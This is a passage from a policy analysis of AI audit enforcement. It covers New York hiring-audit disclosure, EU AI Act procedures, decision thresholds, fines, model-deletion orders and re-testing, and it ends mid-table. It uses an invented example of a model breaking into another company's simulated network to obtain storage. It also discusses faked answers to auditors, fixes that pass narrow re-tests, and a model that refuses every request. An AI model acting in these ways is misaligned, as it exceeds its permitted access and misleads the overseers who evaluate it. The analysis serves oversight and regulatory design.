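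An audit that nobody has to act on may be worse than no audit if it persuades people that a system is safe. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a general version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they check whether an organisation has systems for controlling it. Organisations then put effort into producing records that auditors can check. This reassures the public whether or not the work has improved, and when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits.

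In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Trehu similarly argued that a weak algorithmic audit can hide a system's problems and give a company undeserved credibility, especially when the law does not specify who does the audit, what it covers and what standard the system must meet.

New York City provides some evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening was free from "any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study showing how hiring tools can pass bias audits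 while still discriminating by race and role. None of this proves that the law left applicants worse off, because nobody has measured discrimination before and after it took effect.

Defenders of disclosure argue that an audit law does not need to order repairs, because once an audit is published, applicants can avoid employers with bad results, lawyers can bring discrimination cases, and vendors can compete to offer fairer tools. Publication clearly did not work well for applicants in New York. Trained students often could not find an audit in half an hour, and none of the reports in the Cornell study explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. An applicant who objected to the software had no general right to a human review.

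Publishing the audits was more useful to researchers and public auditors. The 32 companies in DCWP's review came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller's staff could re-examine them to check the agency's work. They found the potential violations and got the agency to promise changes.

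But those promises came about two and a half years after enforcement began, and the review covered only companies that had published something. An employer that illegally kept its audit private was safer from scrutiny than one that posted a flawed audit. Requiring every employer that uses hiring software to register it with the city, even if the employer believes it is exempt, would remove much of that advantage. Outsiders could then use the published audits to help find employers that had hidden their results, as well as mistakes in the audits themselves.

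## How a regulator investigates and decides

New York City and California leave most decisions about a faulty AI system to the company that makes or uses it. The EU AI Act gives more of those decisions to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

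A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) summarises the legal duties that providers of these models have had since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission's examples of these risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical or biological incidents.

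Suppose a firm audits one of these models without the provider's involvement. An auditor model gives it ordinary office tools and asks it to back up some files. In 12 of 200 runs, the audited model breaks into another company's simulated network to get more storage. The firm thinks the provider has not done enough to reduce the risk, and wants the Commission to act.

### What the law asks for at each step

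Most of the procedure is in five articles of the Act: *Article 90* on alerts, *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on testing, *Article 93* on required measures and *Article 101* on fines. The European Commission added detailed procedural rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out most of the procedure.

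| Step | Who decides | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the Act's scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | The information is necessary to assess whether the provider complies |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states | Too little information from requests, or a systemic risk to investigate |
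| Measures to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | The Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" arising from an Article 92 evaluation |
| Urgent interim measures (procedural rules) | The Commission | A breach on first examination of the evidence, and an urgent risk of serious damage |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, after the provider has had a chance to respond |

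None of these provisions mentions automated audits, so the decision-makers choose how much weight to give a finding. The firm's result could support an alert, which requires only suspicion. But it could not by itself justify an order to reduce a systemic risk, because the Commission must evaluate the model before issuing one.

A person must make every decision in the table. Officials may use software to prepare a decision, and the rules do not specify how thoroughly they must check its output. But the provider can challenge the decision in court, where an official who copied an automated finding into it would have to defend that finding.

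### What can start a case

The Commission has three channels for reporting suspected breaches, and the audit firm probably cannot use any of them. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). The AI Office also takes such complaints, but only about certain AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes breaches of model providers' duties.

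Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can also complain about the model's provider under Article 89, giving the facts, the rule and their reasons. A company whose tutoring app runs on the model could submit the audit firm's report as evidence, but it might be reluctant to accuse a supplier it depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the complainant must give its name, the accused provider can get access to the file, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it.

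The third channel takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider. It opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). Staff of an auditor hired by the provider could perhaps report as contractors, but the firm in this example has no such connection.

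The firm can still write to the AI Office, which may monitor providers on its own initiative under Article 89, as published on ai-act-law.eu. The article does not require the office to reply. The firm's best option is probably to persuade the Act's scientific panel.

### Qualified alerts

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and may include information that the panel gathered itself. Members could therefore rerun the audit firm's tests before relying on them.

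The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures. An alert needs votes from a majority of all members, or 31 of 60. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair can have one arranged, and the firm could present its transcripts there. If at least a third of the members agree, the expert leading one of the panel's tasks can also ask the AI Office to get information from the provider. The office may refuse but must give the panel its reasons.

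The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, starting once it has all the information it needs. It then decides whether to use its powers or close the alert. The rules do not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, and they do not expressly require anyone to publish the alert. The panel must meet a higher threshold to send an alert than to request information, but it has a weaker right to an explanation if the office does nothing.

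An alert can also lead to a change in a model's legal status. If an audit shows that a model has abilities comparable to the most advanced models', the panel can warn that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. If the model is then classified as having systemic risk, its provider would take on the extra duties.

### Requests for information

The AI Office can ask for the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It may first talk to the provider informally, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers can answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. According to McNeil, the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

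In the example, the office might ask which version of the model the firm had tested, whether the provider's own tests had found similar break-ins, and what the provider did about them. It should also ask the provider to keep that version, because a provider that has replaced the model by the time the evaluation begins may have nothing comparable to hand over. Article 91 does not expressly give the office the power to order this.

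The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duty to evaluate and reduce that risk. The requests seem more like a general check on providers than a response to a particular finding. Christoph (2026) had recommended such a check in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, arguing that it would reveal gaps before they became normal practice.

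Christoph notes that providers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect fewer requests than those that didn't. That saves staff time, but signing the code does not prove that a company follows it. A credible audit finding about a signatory is a good reason to ask it the same detailed questions as a company that didn't sign.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it. The procedural rules let the Commission demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees, and the provider may not slow or restrict it in ways that materially impede the evaluation. Such access should help most when officials suspect a provider of faking its model's answers, since Goyal and colleagues found that auditors could detect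 the faking only if they could see inside the model.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could learn what the evaluators asked and train the model to pass. But then the Commission may hold the only record of the evaluation, and if the provider later disputes a transcript, there may be nothing independent to compare it with. The evaluators could reduce this risk by giving a hash of each file to an outside body, such as a court registry, on the day of the test.

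The outside experts must be independent of every AI provider. To judge this, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. This matters because some of the best-known evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, now have agreements with OpenAI. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

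These evaluators would score 3 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the provider neither chooses them nor decides what they can see. Their results could still be wrong. The AI Office's own evaluation may be an automated audit, and the procedural rules do not require evaluators to measure their detection rate or false-flag rate. If the office reruns the firm's 200 conversations with the same auditor model, it may repeat the firm's mistakes even though it has better access.

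### Requiring changes

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures, but a provider that ignores the request can face a fine. The Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. During a structured dialogue, the provider may offer commitments instead. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

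Only the clause on reducing systemic risks requires an Article 92 evaluation. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could withdraw a model without evaluating it but would need an evaluation to order a milder safeguard. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because the measure has to be proportionate.

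The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach on first examination. An outside audit could have its greatest influence here, because the Commission does not need to finish its own evaluation first. But the audit would have to help show a breach of the Act as well as a danger. A provider might also argue that only the Act itself could create this power, and that Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures.

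### The provider's reply

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can see the Commission's file only after the Commission sends these findings. The provider then receives every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file without deletions, provided they keep the contents from the provider.

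If the Commission cites the audit firm's report in its findings but never obtained the 200 transcripts, these experts cannot check the findings. They could not tell, for instance, whether the auditor model had suggested the break-ins. In the invented hiring case, the regulator lost its fine because of a similar gap. The Commission should get the complete audit file, including the 188 runs in which nothing happened, before it relies on the result.

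The detailed rules on replies and file access apply only to cases that may end in a fine, even though withdrawing a leading model could cost its provider more. For other measures, Article 94 gives providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives providers a general right to see their file.

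The Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A transcript can show what a model did but not what the provider's staff knew. If the provider's own tests found the same break-ins in March and it released the model unchanged in May, its internal emails would be much better evidence of negligence than more automated runs.

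The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. An audit firm that deletes its files after six months may therefore destroy evidence that the Commission could still use. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The AI Office's capacity

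*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. Two days later, a Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The whole office had 145 staff, including 38 who worked on AI safety and 34 who worked on regulation and compliance. McNeil described another 38 people as a new team about to start work, but Soares reported that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

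If four people needed three months to evaluate one model, 36 people could evaluate 36 models a year if they did nothing else. An automated audit can raise that many alarms in a day. In the earlier example of a regulator's sweep, only about one alarm in five was right, so an office that evaluated every flagged model would spend most of the year on sound ones. The office needs people who can reject weak findings quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

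The office was also slow to fill senior posts. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, and even then it had no lead scientific adviser (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The adviser's job includes leading the scientific approach to testing models (Euronews, 2025). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify systems that behave partly at random, became lead scientific adviser as enforcement began (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

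### Hiring software and national authorities

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, so the AI Office would not normally handle the invented case of the biased hiring model. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, for systems whose developer also made the underlying model. For these systems, the office can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, PPC Land reports. The office may therefore have stronger powers to investigate a leading AI company's chatbot than to investigate the model inside it.

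National authorities can get help from the AI Office. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, the office has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant. If an authority suspects a breach in a system that only the AI Office may supervise, it can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines, a stronger duty than it has to its own scientific panel.

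The European Union postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An authority that received the hiring audit in December 2026 therefore could not find a breach of those requirements, but it could use discrimination or data protection law if it had powers under those laws.

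The delay gives governments time to prepare. OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, points out that enforcement will depend on member states appointing suitable authorities and giving them enough resources. An authority without technical staff might be unable to check even an excellent audit in 2028.

### Institutes that can test but not punish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models for their governments. Neither can force a company to provide a model, order it to fix a fault or fine it. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems that developers fixed before release, so they can influence companies that cooperate. But Anthropic declined to submit a model to a British institute, Semafor reported.

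On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The finding had no automatic legal effect. In the UK, it did not oblige OpenAI to change or withdraw the model, because AISI cannot issue orders.

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. If OpenAI's framework promises particular safeguards for models with such abilities, the finding could help show that OpenAI had to provide them, but it would not create a new duty.

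In the EU, the finding could give the scientific panel reason to suspect a risk, or prompt the AI Office to ask questions. It would not establish a breach, because providers may offer a model with dangerous abilities if they meet their duties, including reducing systemic risks. The Commission would need to know how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, but they were switched off in AISI's test. A finding that a company had rated a model far too low would be stronger evidence of a breach, because it would cast doubt on the company's own evaluation.

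### Should the testers also enforce the law?

The EU's AI Office can test a model and prepare a case against its provider, while AISI and CAISI only test. Separating testing from enforcement can encourage companies to cooperate, because a developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers whose colleagues cannot use the results to fine the company. Early access is useful because problems are usually easier to fix before release. Testers who do not bring cases also have less reason to look for evidence that supports one.

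Political pressure is another reason to keep testing and enforcement apart. Soares reports that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. If threats like this make the Commission reluctant to punish an American company, its officials may also become reluctant to test that company's models or publish the results. A separate institute could still publish, although its own government might put similar pressure on it.

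Enforcers that run their own tests can design an evaluation around the legal question and keep records that will withstand challenge in a hearing. They can also act on the result, as the pollution board in Gujarat could. By contrast, the Belfer Center found that adverse findings about AI models almost never led to binding action.

The power to demand access can be separated from the power to punish. A law could give an independent institute the right to test any advanced model and leave orders and fines to a regulator. Companies might be less open with the institute than they are with AISI now, because the regulator could use the institute's findings. But they could no longer refuse testing, and the people who judged the model would not be the ones seeking a penalty.

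That arrangement would fail if the regulator could ignore the institute. The AI Act already has a suitable rule, which requires the AI Office to answer national authorities within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. That rule could be extended to the scientific panel's alerts and to serious findings from public institutes such as AISI. An official would then have to read each finding and explain in writing why the office had or had not opened a case, though the office could still disagree with the testers.

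## Deciding when evidence is enough and which remedy fits

An official who must give written reasons for acting on a finding has to decide how certain they need to be, which depends on what they plan to do. They need to be more certain to order a recall than to send a letter, because a mistaken recall can take a company's main product off the market rather than just waste a few days of its lawyers' time.

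Courts also vary the standard of proof with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the numbers that some scholars attach to these standards, though judges rarely do so. In most civil cases, the claim must be more likely true than not, or above 50 percent. Some weighty civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital against their will, require about 75 to 80 percent. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which might mean about 95 percent. The same facts can therefore lead to different results. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but he later lost a civil case over the same killings.

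### A threshold for acting

Suppose *p* is the probability that a fault is real, *F* is the cost of acting when it isn't, and *M* is the cost of not acting when it is. If the authority acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

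The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the threshold for conviction at trial from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is a 90 percent probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 percent. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the problem to medicine, where how certain doctors need to be before treating someone depends on how much the treatment would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

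Take the invented model that broke into another company's simulated network while backing up files. The European Commission might consider three responses, with these invented costs:

| Response | *F*: cost if the model is sound | *M*: cost of not responding this way if the model is faulty | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal question | €50,000 in staff time | €5 million in harm that an early answer would have prevented | 1% |
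| A two-week block on the model's access to outside networks | €1 million in lost business | €9 million in damage from break-ins during those weeks | 10% |
| Withdrawal from the market | €400 million in losses to the provider and its customers | €100 million in harm that the block would not have prevented | 80% |

In the earlier example of a regulator's sweep, a system flagged by one test had a 19 percent chance of being faulty. At these costs, that would justify the block but not a withdrawal. Flags from two independent tests raised the chance to 73 percent, which is still not enough for a withdrawal. The Commission would need further evidence, such as records of real break-ins, and the block would give it time to look for that evidence.

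The threshold for a withdrawal also depends on the authority's other options. If customers run the model on their own computers, the Commission may be unable to enforce a network block. If the harm that only a withdrawal can prevent is then €1.6 billion, the threshold falls from 80 to 20 percent, although the evidence about the model is the same.

### What the formula leaves out

People will disagree about the costs. The provider knows most about what a withdrawal would cost and has a reason to exaggerate. An official can avoid some of the argument by first calculating how much harm would justify the withdrawal. At a probability of 73 percent, a €400 million withdrawal is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than about €148 million in harm, so the official only has to judge whether the harm would exceed that figure.

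This is harder when the feared harm is a rare disaster. If *M* is €400 billion, the threshold for the same withdrawal is 0.1 percent, so almost any suspicion would justify it. But even a real fault may be very unlikely to cause the disaster. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is €40 million and the threshold is 91 percent. Anyone who cites a possible catastrophe to justify a drastic measure should also have to estimate how likely the fault is to cause it.

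The losses also fall on different people. In the hiring case, a mistaken suspension would harm the employer and the vendor, while a delay would harm rejected applicants. A total in euros can understate the harm to applicants, because their lost wages may be small compared with a company's lost sales. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that people differ over rules for which companies need an audit, with some more willing to accept unnecessary audits and others more willing to accept missed dangers. An official should record who bears each loss as well as the total.

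Some rights should be protected even when protecting them costs more than it saves. Suppose a fair hiring model would cost the employer €2 million more than a biased one, and the biased one would cost women €1 million in lost wages. The employer still may not discriminate. The formula can help an official decide whether the evidence of discrimination is strong enough to act on, but not whether to stop discrimination once it is proven.

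A high probability may also rest on the wrong kind of evidence. If 95 percent of the companies using a tool broke a rule, the formula could justify fining any one of them without looking at its records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal scholar Alex Stein's view that evidence against someone must also hold up when their individual case is examined. This is a good reason not to fine a company on statistics alone, though statistics may still justify asking it questions.

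Scholars still disagree about using such thresholds in court. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs". The law professor Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that numbers could lead jurors to treat their work as mechanical. A regulator has more room than a jury to use the formula because it can choose among many remedies, but a statute or a court may set a higher standard than the formula would.

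An authority should not turn its chosen threshold into a permanent cut-off score. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), a study of software that flags suspected money laundering, points out that the best cut-off depends on how common the crime is, how the software's scores are distributed and what each kind of mistake costs. All of these can change. An audit score that once meant an 80 percent chance of a fault may indicate a much lower chance once most companies have fixed that fault.

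### Persuade first, then escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators normally start with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator warns it, then penalises it, and finally excludes it from the market, for instance by revoking its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom. Many companies will fix a problem once someone explains it, and punishing them immediately can make them defensive. But persuasion works best when the company believes the regulator can and will impose harsher measures.

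This approach fits the threshold formula well. Each successive step does more harm if the authority is wrong, and the company's response to one step provides evidence for the next. Ignoring a clear warning is also evidence of negligence.

The AI Act contains most of the enforcement steps, from dialogue to withdrawing a model from the market, but the Commission can start with a stronger measure when a case is serious. The threat of withdrawal is less credible when thousands of businesses depend on the model, because withdrawing it would harm them too.

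The main objection to graduated enforcement is that it can be too slow. If a regulator spends a month each on persuasion, a warning and a final demand, a model that causes 40 break-ins a day will cause about 3,600 before any penalty. Some harm also can't be undone. Nobody can take back stolen medical records, and a company that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies.

Interim measures answer part of this objection, because the authority can stop the harm first and then work through the steps. But the European Commission's procedural rules don't limit how long these measures can last. A short block costs the provider some sales, while a long one may drive its customers away permanently, so *F* can grow faster than the harm the block prevents. The Commission should give every interim measure an end date and renew it only if the evidence still justifies the cost. An interim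 measure for model weights is of little use once they have been published.

### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if breaking the rule is a bad bet. If the company gains *G* from a breach and has a chance *c* of being caught and fined, its expected fine is *c* times the fine. That must be more than *G*, so

fine > *G* / *c*

Suppose a provider had a worldwide turnover of €10 billion last year. Skipping a safety evaluation would let it release a model two months early, which is worth €60 million. If it has a one in four chance of being caught, a fine above €240 million would deter it. If the chance is one in ten, the fine must exceed €600 million.

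Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, which is €300 million for this provider. That is enough in the first case but only half of what the second requires. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum, the provider's chance of being caught would have to be above 20 percent for the fine to deter it.

The Act's alternative cap of €15 million applies to companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the cap is 15 percent of turnover, but if the chance of being caught is one in ten, a fine of that size deters only breaches that would gain the company less than €1.5 million.

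The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a provider's turnover rises from €2 billion to €10 billion in a year, its cap is €60 million, or 0.6 percent of its current turnover.

Actual fines may be well below the cap. The Act says fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and these aims can conflict. Under the formula, a company that gained €60 million would pay €600 million because nine others like it would escape, which a court might find disproportionate. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider made. But companies fear lawsuits and lost customers as well as fines, so a fine smaller than *G* / *c* may still deter them.

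Raising the chance of being caught also lowers the fine needed. In the example, if automated audits raised that chance from one in ten to one in four, the necessary fine would fall from €600 million to €240 million, which is within the cap. This works only if the authority follows up the findings, because *c* is the chance of paying a fine, which an unread audit report does not increase.

### Deleting models

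A remedy can also take away what the company gained. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this by ordering companies to delete AI models as well as the data they should not have used. It particularly needs such orders because it cannot impose a fine for many first offences.

The best-known case concerns Everalbum, the developer of the photo app Ever. In a complaint announced in January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on, but had switched it on automatically for everyone except users in three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

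Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with any models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it had 90 days to destroy the models, including any developed even partly with the illegally collected data. Everalbum owed no damages or civil penalties unless it later broke the order, JD Supra reports. The FTC had already ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms in 2019, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

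The privacy group EPIC explains in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that a business should not go on profiting from a model that it built or improved with illegally obtained data. Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of the benefit. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Disgorgement* that removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is often extremely difficult or impossible. The company may therefore have to destroy the whole model, even if only one in a thousand training photos was obtained illegally.

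It is also difficult to verify that a company has deleted a model. In January 2022, Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the models. Mintz treats this report as proof that such orders lead companies to destroy algorithms, but the report is the company's own account.

A more recent example is the FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group, which included no fine. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, contrary to OkCupid's privacy policy. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not say how long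 it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them survive. Deleting the models twelve years after the transfer could do little about any profit Clarifai had already made from them.

Automated audits usually find bad behaviour, not unlawfully collected data. For these faults, the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid may be a better precedent. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats the case as an expansion of deletion orders, and distinguishes orders based on data from those based on use. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face-recognition system had falsely matched customers with suspected shoplifters thousands of times, and that staff had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

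The settlement proposed in December 2023 banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell customers when a biometric system led to action against them. Outside assessors would examine its data security, but its own chief executive would certify each year that it was following the order. For many faults, a ban on one use will be a better remedy than deletion, because it stops the harm without destroying a model that works well elsewhere.

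### Closing a finding

Someone must decide when a company has done enough. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a proposal from October, describe a procedure for this. Their audits examine people instead of models. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research, much of which an AI may have written, and questions the staff responsible to find out whether they understand it. There are three grades (pass, conditional pass and failure), but an audit can be in any of six states:

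| State | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Pass | Nothing; any recommendations are optional |
| Conditional pass | The manager responsible fixes a less critical gap by a deadline |
| Failure | It pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, and a senior executive is responsible for a fix by a deadline |
| Unable to assess | It observes the same restrictions as after a failure until the audit meeting takes place |
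| Appeal pending | It keeps observing the restrictions unless it completes the fix or the appeal changes them |
| Remediation verified | Nothing further; the restrictions end |

The procedure would also suit faults in models. A named owner prevents departments from passing the problem to one another, and the company can't close the finding itself, because the auditors have to verify the fix. "Unable to assess" is particularly useful because, without it, a company could avoid a bad result by delaying a meeting or failing to produce its logs.

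The staff can correct a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board. The board should rely mainly on records of the original meeting, since the staff could study before a new one. For the same reason, an authority hearing an appeal about a model should examine the version the auditor tested, not one the company has since improved.

Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, would lead to harsher consequences. The company would have to suspend the unit's permission to release its work, withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. But the company's own managers would enforce these limits, and the auditors would only monitor them. Nobody has tried the procedure yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial without binding restrictions.

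### Passing a re-test without fixing the fault

Under this proposal, the follow-up after a conditional pass covers only the fix the auditors required. That saves time, but a company could fix an AI model's behavior on the test cases without correcting the underlying fault.

In the invented backup test, the model broke into another company's network in 12 of 200 runs, or 6 percent. Suppose the provider trains it never to touch other networks when backing up files. The auditor repeats the 200 runs and finds no break-ins. But the model had broken in because it needed storage, and it still breaks in during 6 percent of runs when asked to edit a long video or copy a database. If backups make up 5 percent of the tasks that need extra storage, and the model was equally likely to break in during any of them, the fix has prevented only 5 percent of the break-ins.

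The re-test should therefore include new tasks that create the same incentive to break in. Someone other than the provider should write them, and the provider should not see them in advance. If the model passes the old tests but fails the new ones, the fix was too narrow. The evaluators should also check that the model still completes ordinary tasks, because it could avoid break-ins by refusing every request.

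The number of runs matters too. If the fix has reduced the break-in rate to 1 percent, the model still has a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 runs without a break-in. If the company can retake the test, its chance of passing within three attempts is about 35 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the arithmetic is the same as for false alarms. Ruling out a 1 percent rate with 95 percent confidence takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out a 0.1 percent rate takes 2,995.

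Rarer faults can require more tests than anyone could run, but better tests can reduce the number needed. Kaur compares how often a test triggers the harm in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one. If the rates are 90 and 10 percent, one clean result cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If the rates are 90 and 85 percent, even five clean results lower the odds by less than that, because the test triggers the harm almost as often in an acceptable model. An official should ask for both rates before accepting a clean re-test. Running the new tests on the unrepaired version can provide the rate for a dangerous model, which is another reason to make the company keep that version.

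Keeping tests secret helps, but probably not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six AI developers competed for customers and benchmark scores. Withholding the test questions and their weighting brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulated developers gradually learned from their scores what the hidden tests rewarded. Although this is only a simulation, it is a reason to replace hidden tests after each attempt and to withhold detailed scores that a company could train against.

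A fix that passes testing can still fail later. The European Commission can reopen a closed fine case if the measures it requested turn out to be ineffective, if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It can use that power only if it learns of new break-ins, so the decision that closes a finding should name the model version that passed and require the provider to report any recurrence, including in later versions.

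## Human review and the rights of people affected

Under the EU's rule, a person must make each decision about an AI model, but an official could still approve a hundred automated findings in an afternoon.

The best evidence on what happens when officials trust software too much comes from benefits and tax offices. Three governments used automated systems to accuse large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud, and many of the accusations were false. These systems assessed citizens rather than AI, so only some of the lessons apply to automated audits.

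### What a reviewer needs

Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to a US federal advisory body, warns that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". A reviewer needs at least five things:

| What the reviewer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Time | Staff approve whatever arrives in order to clear the queue |
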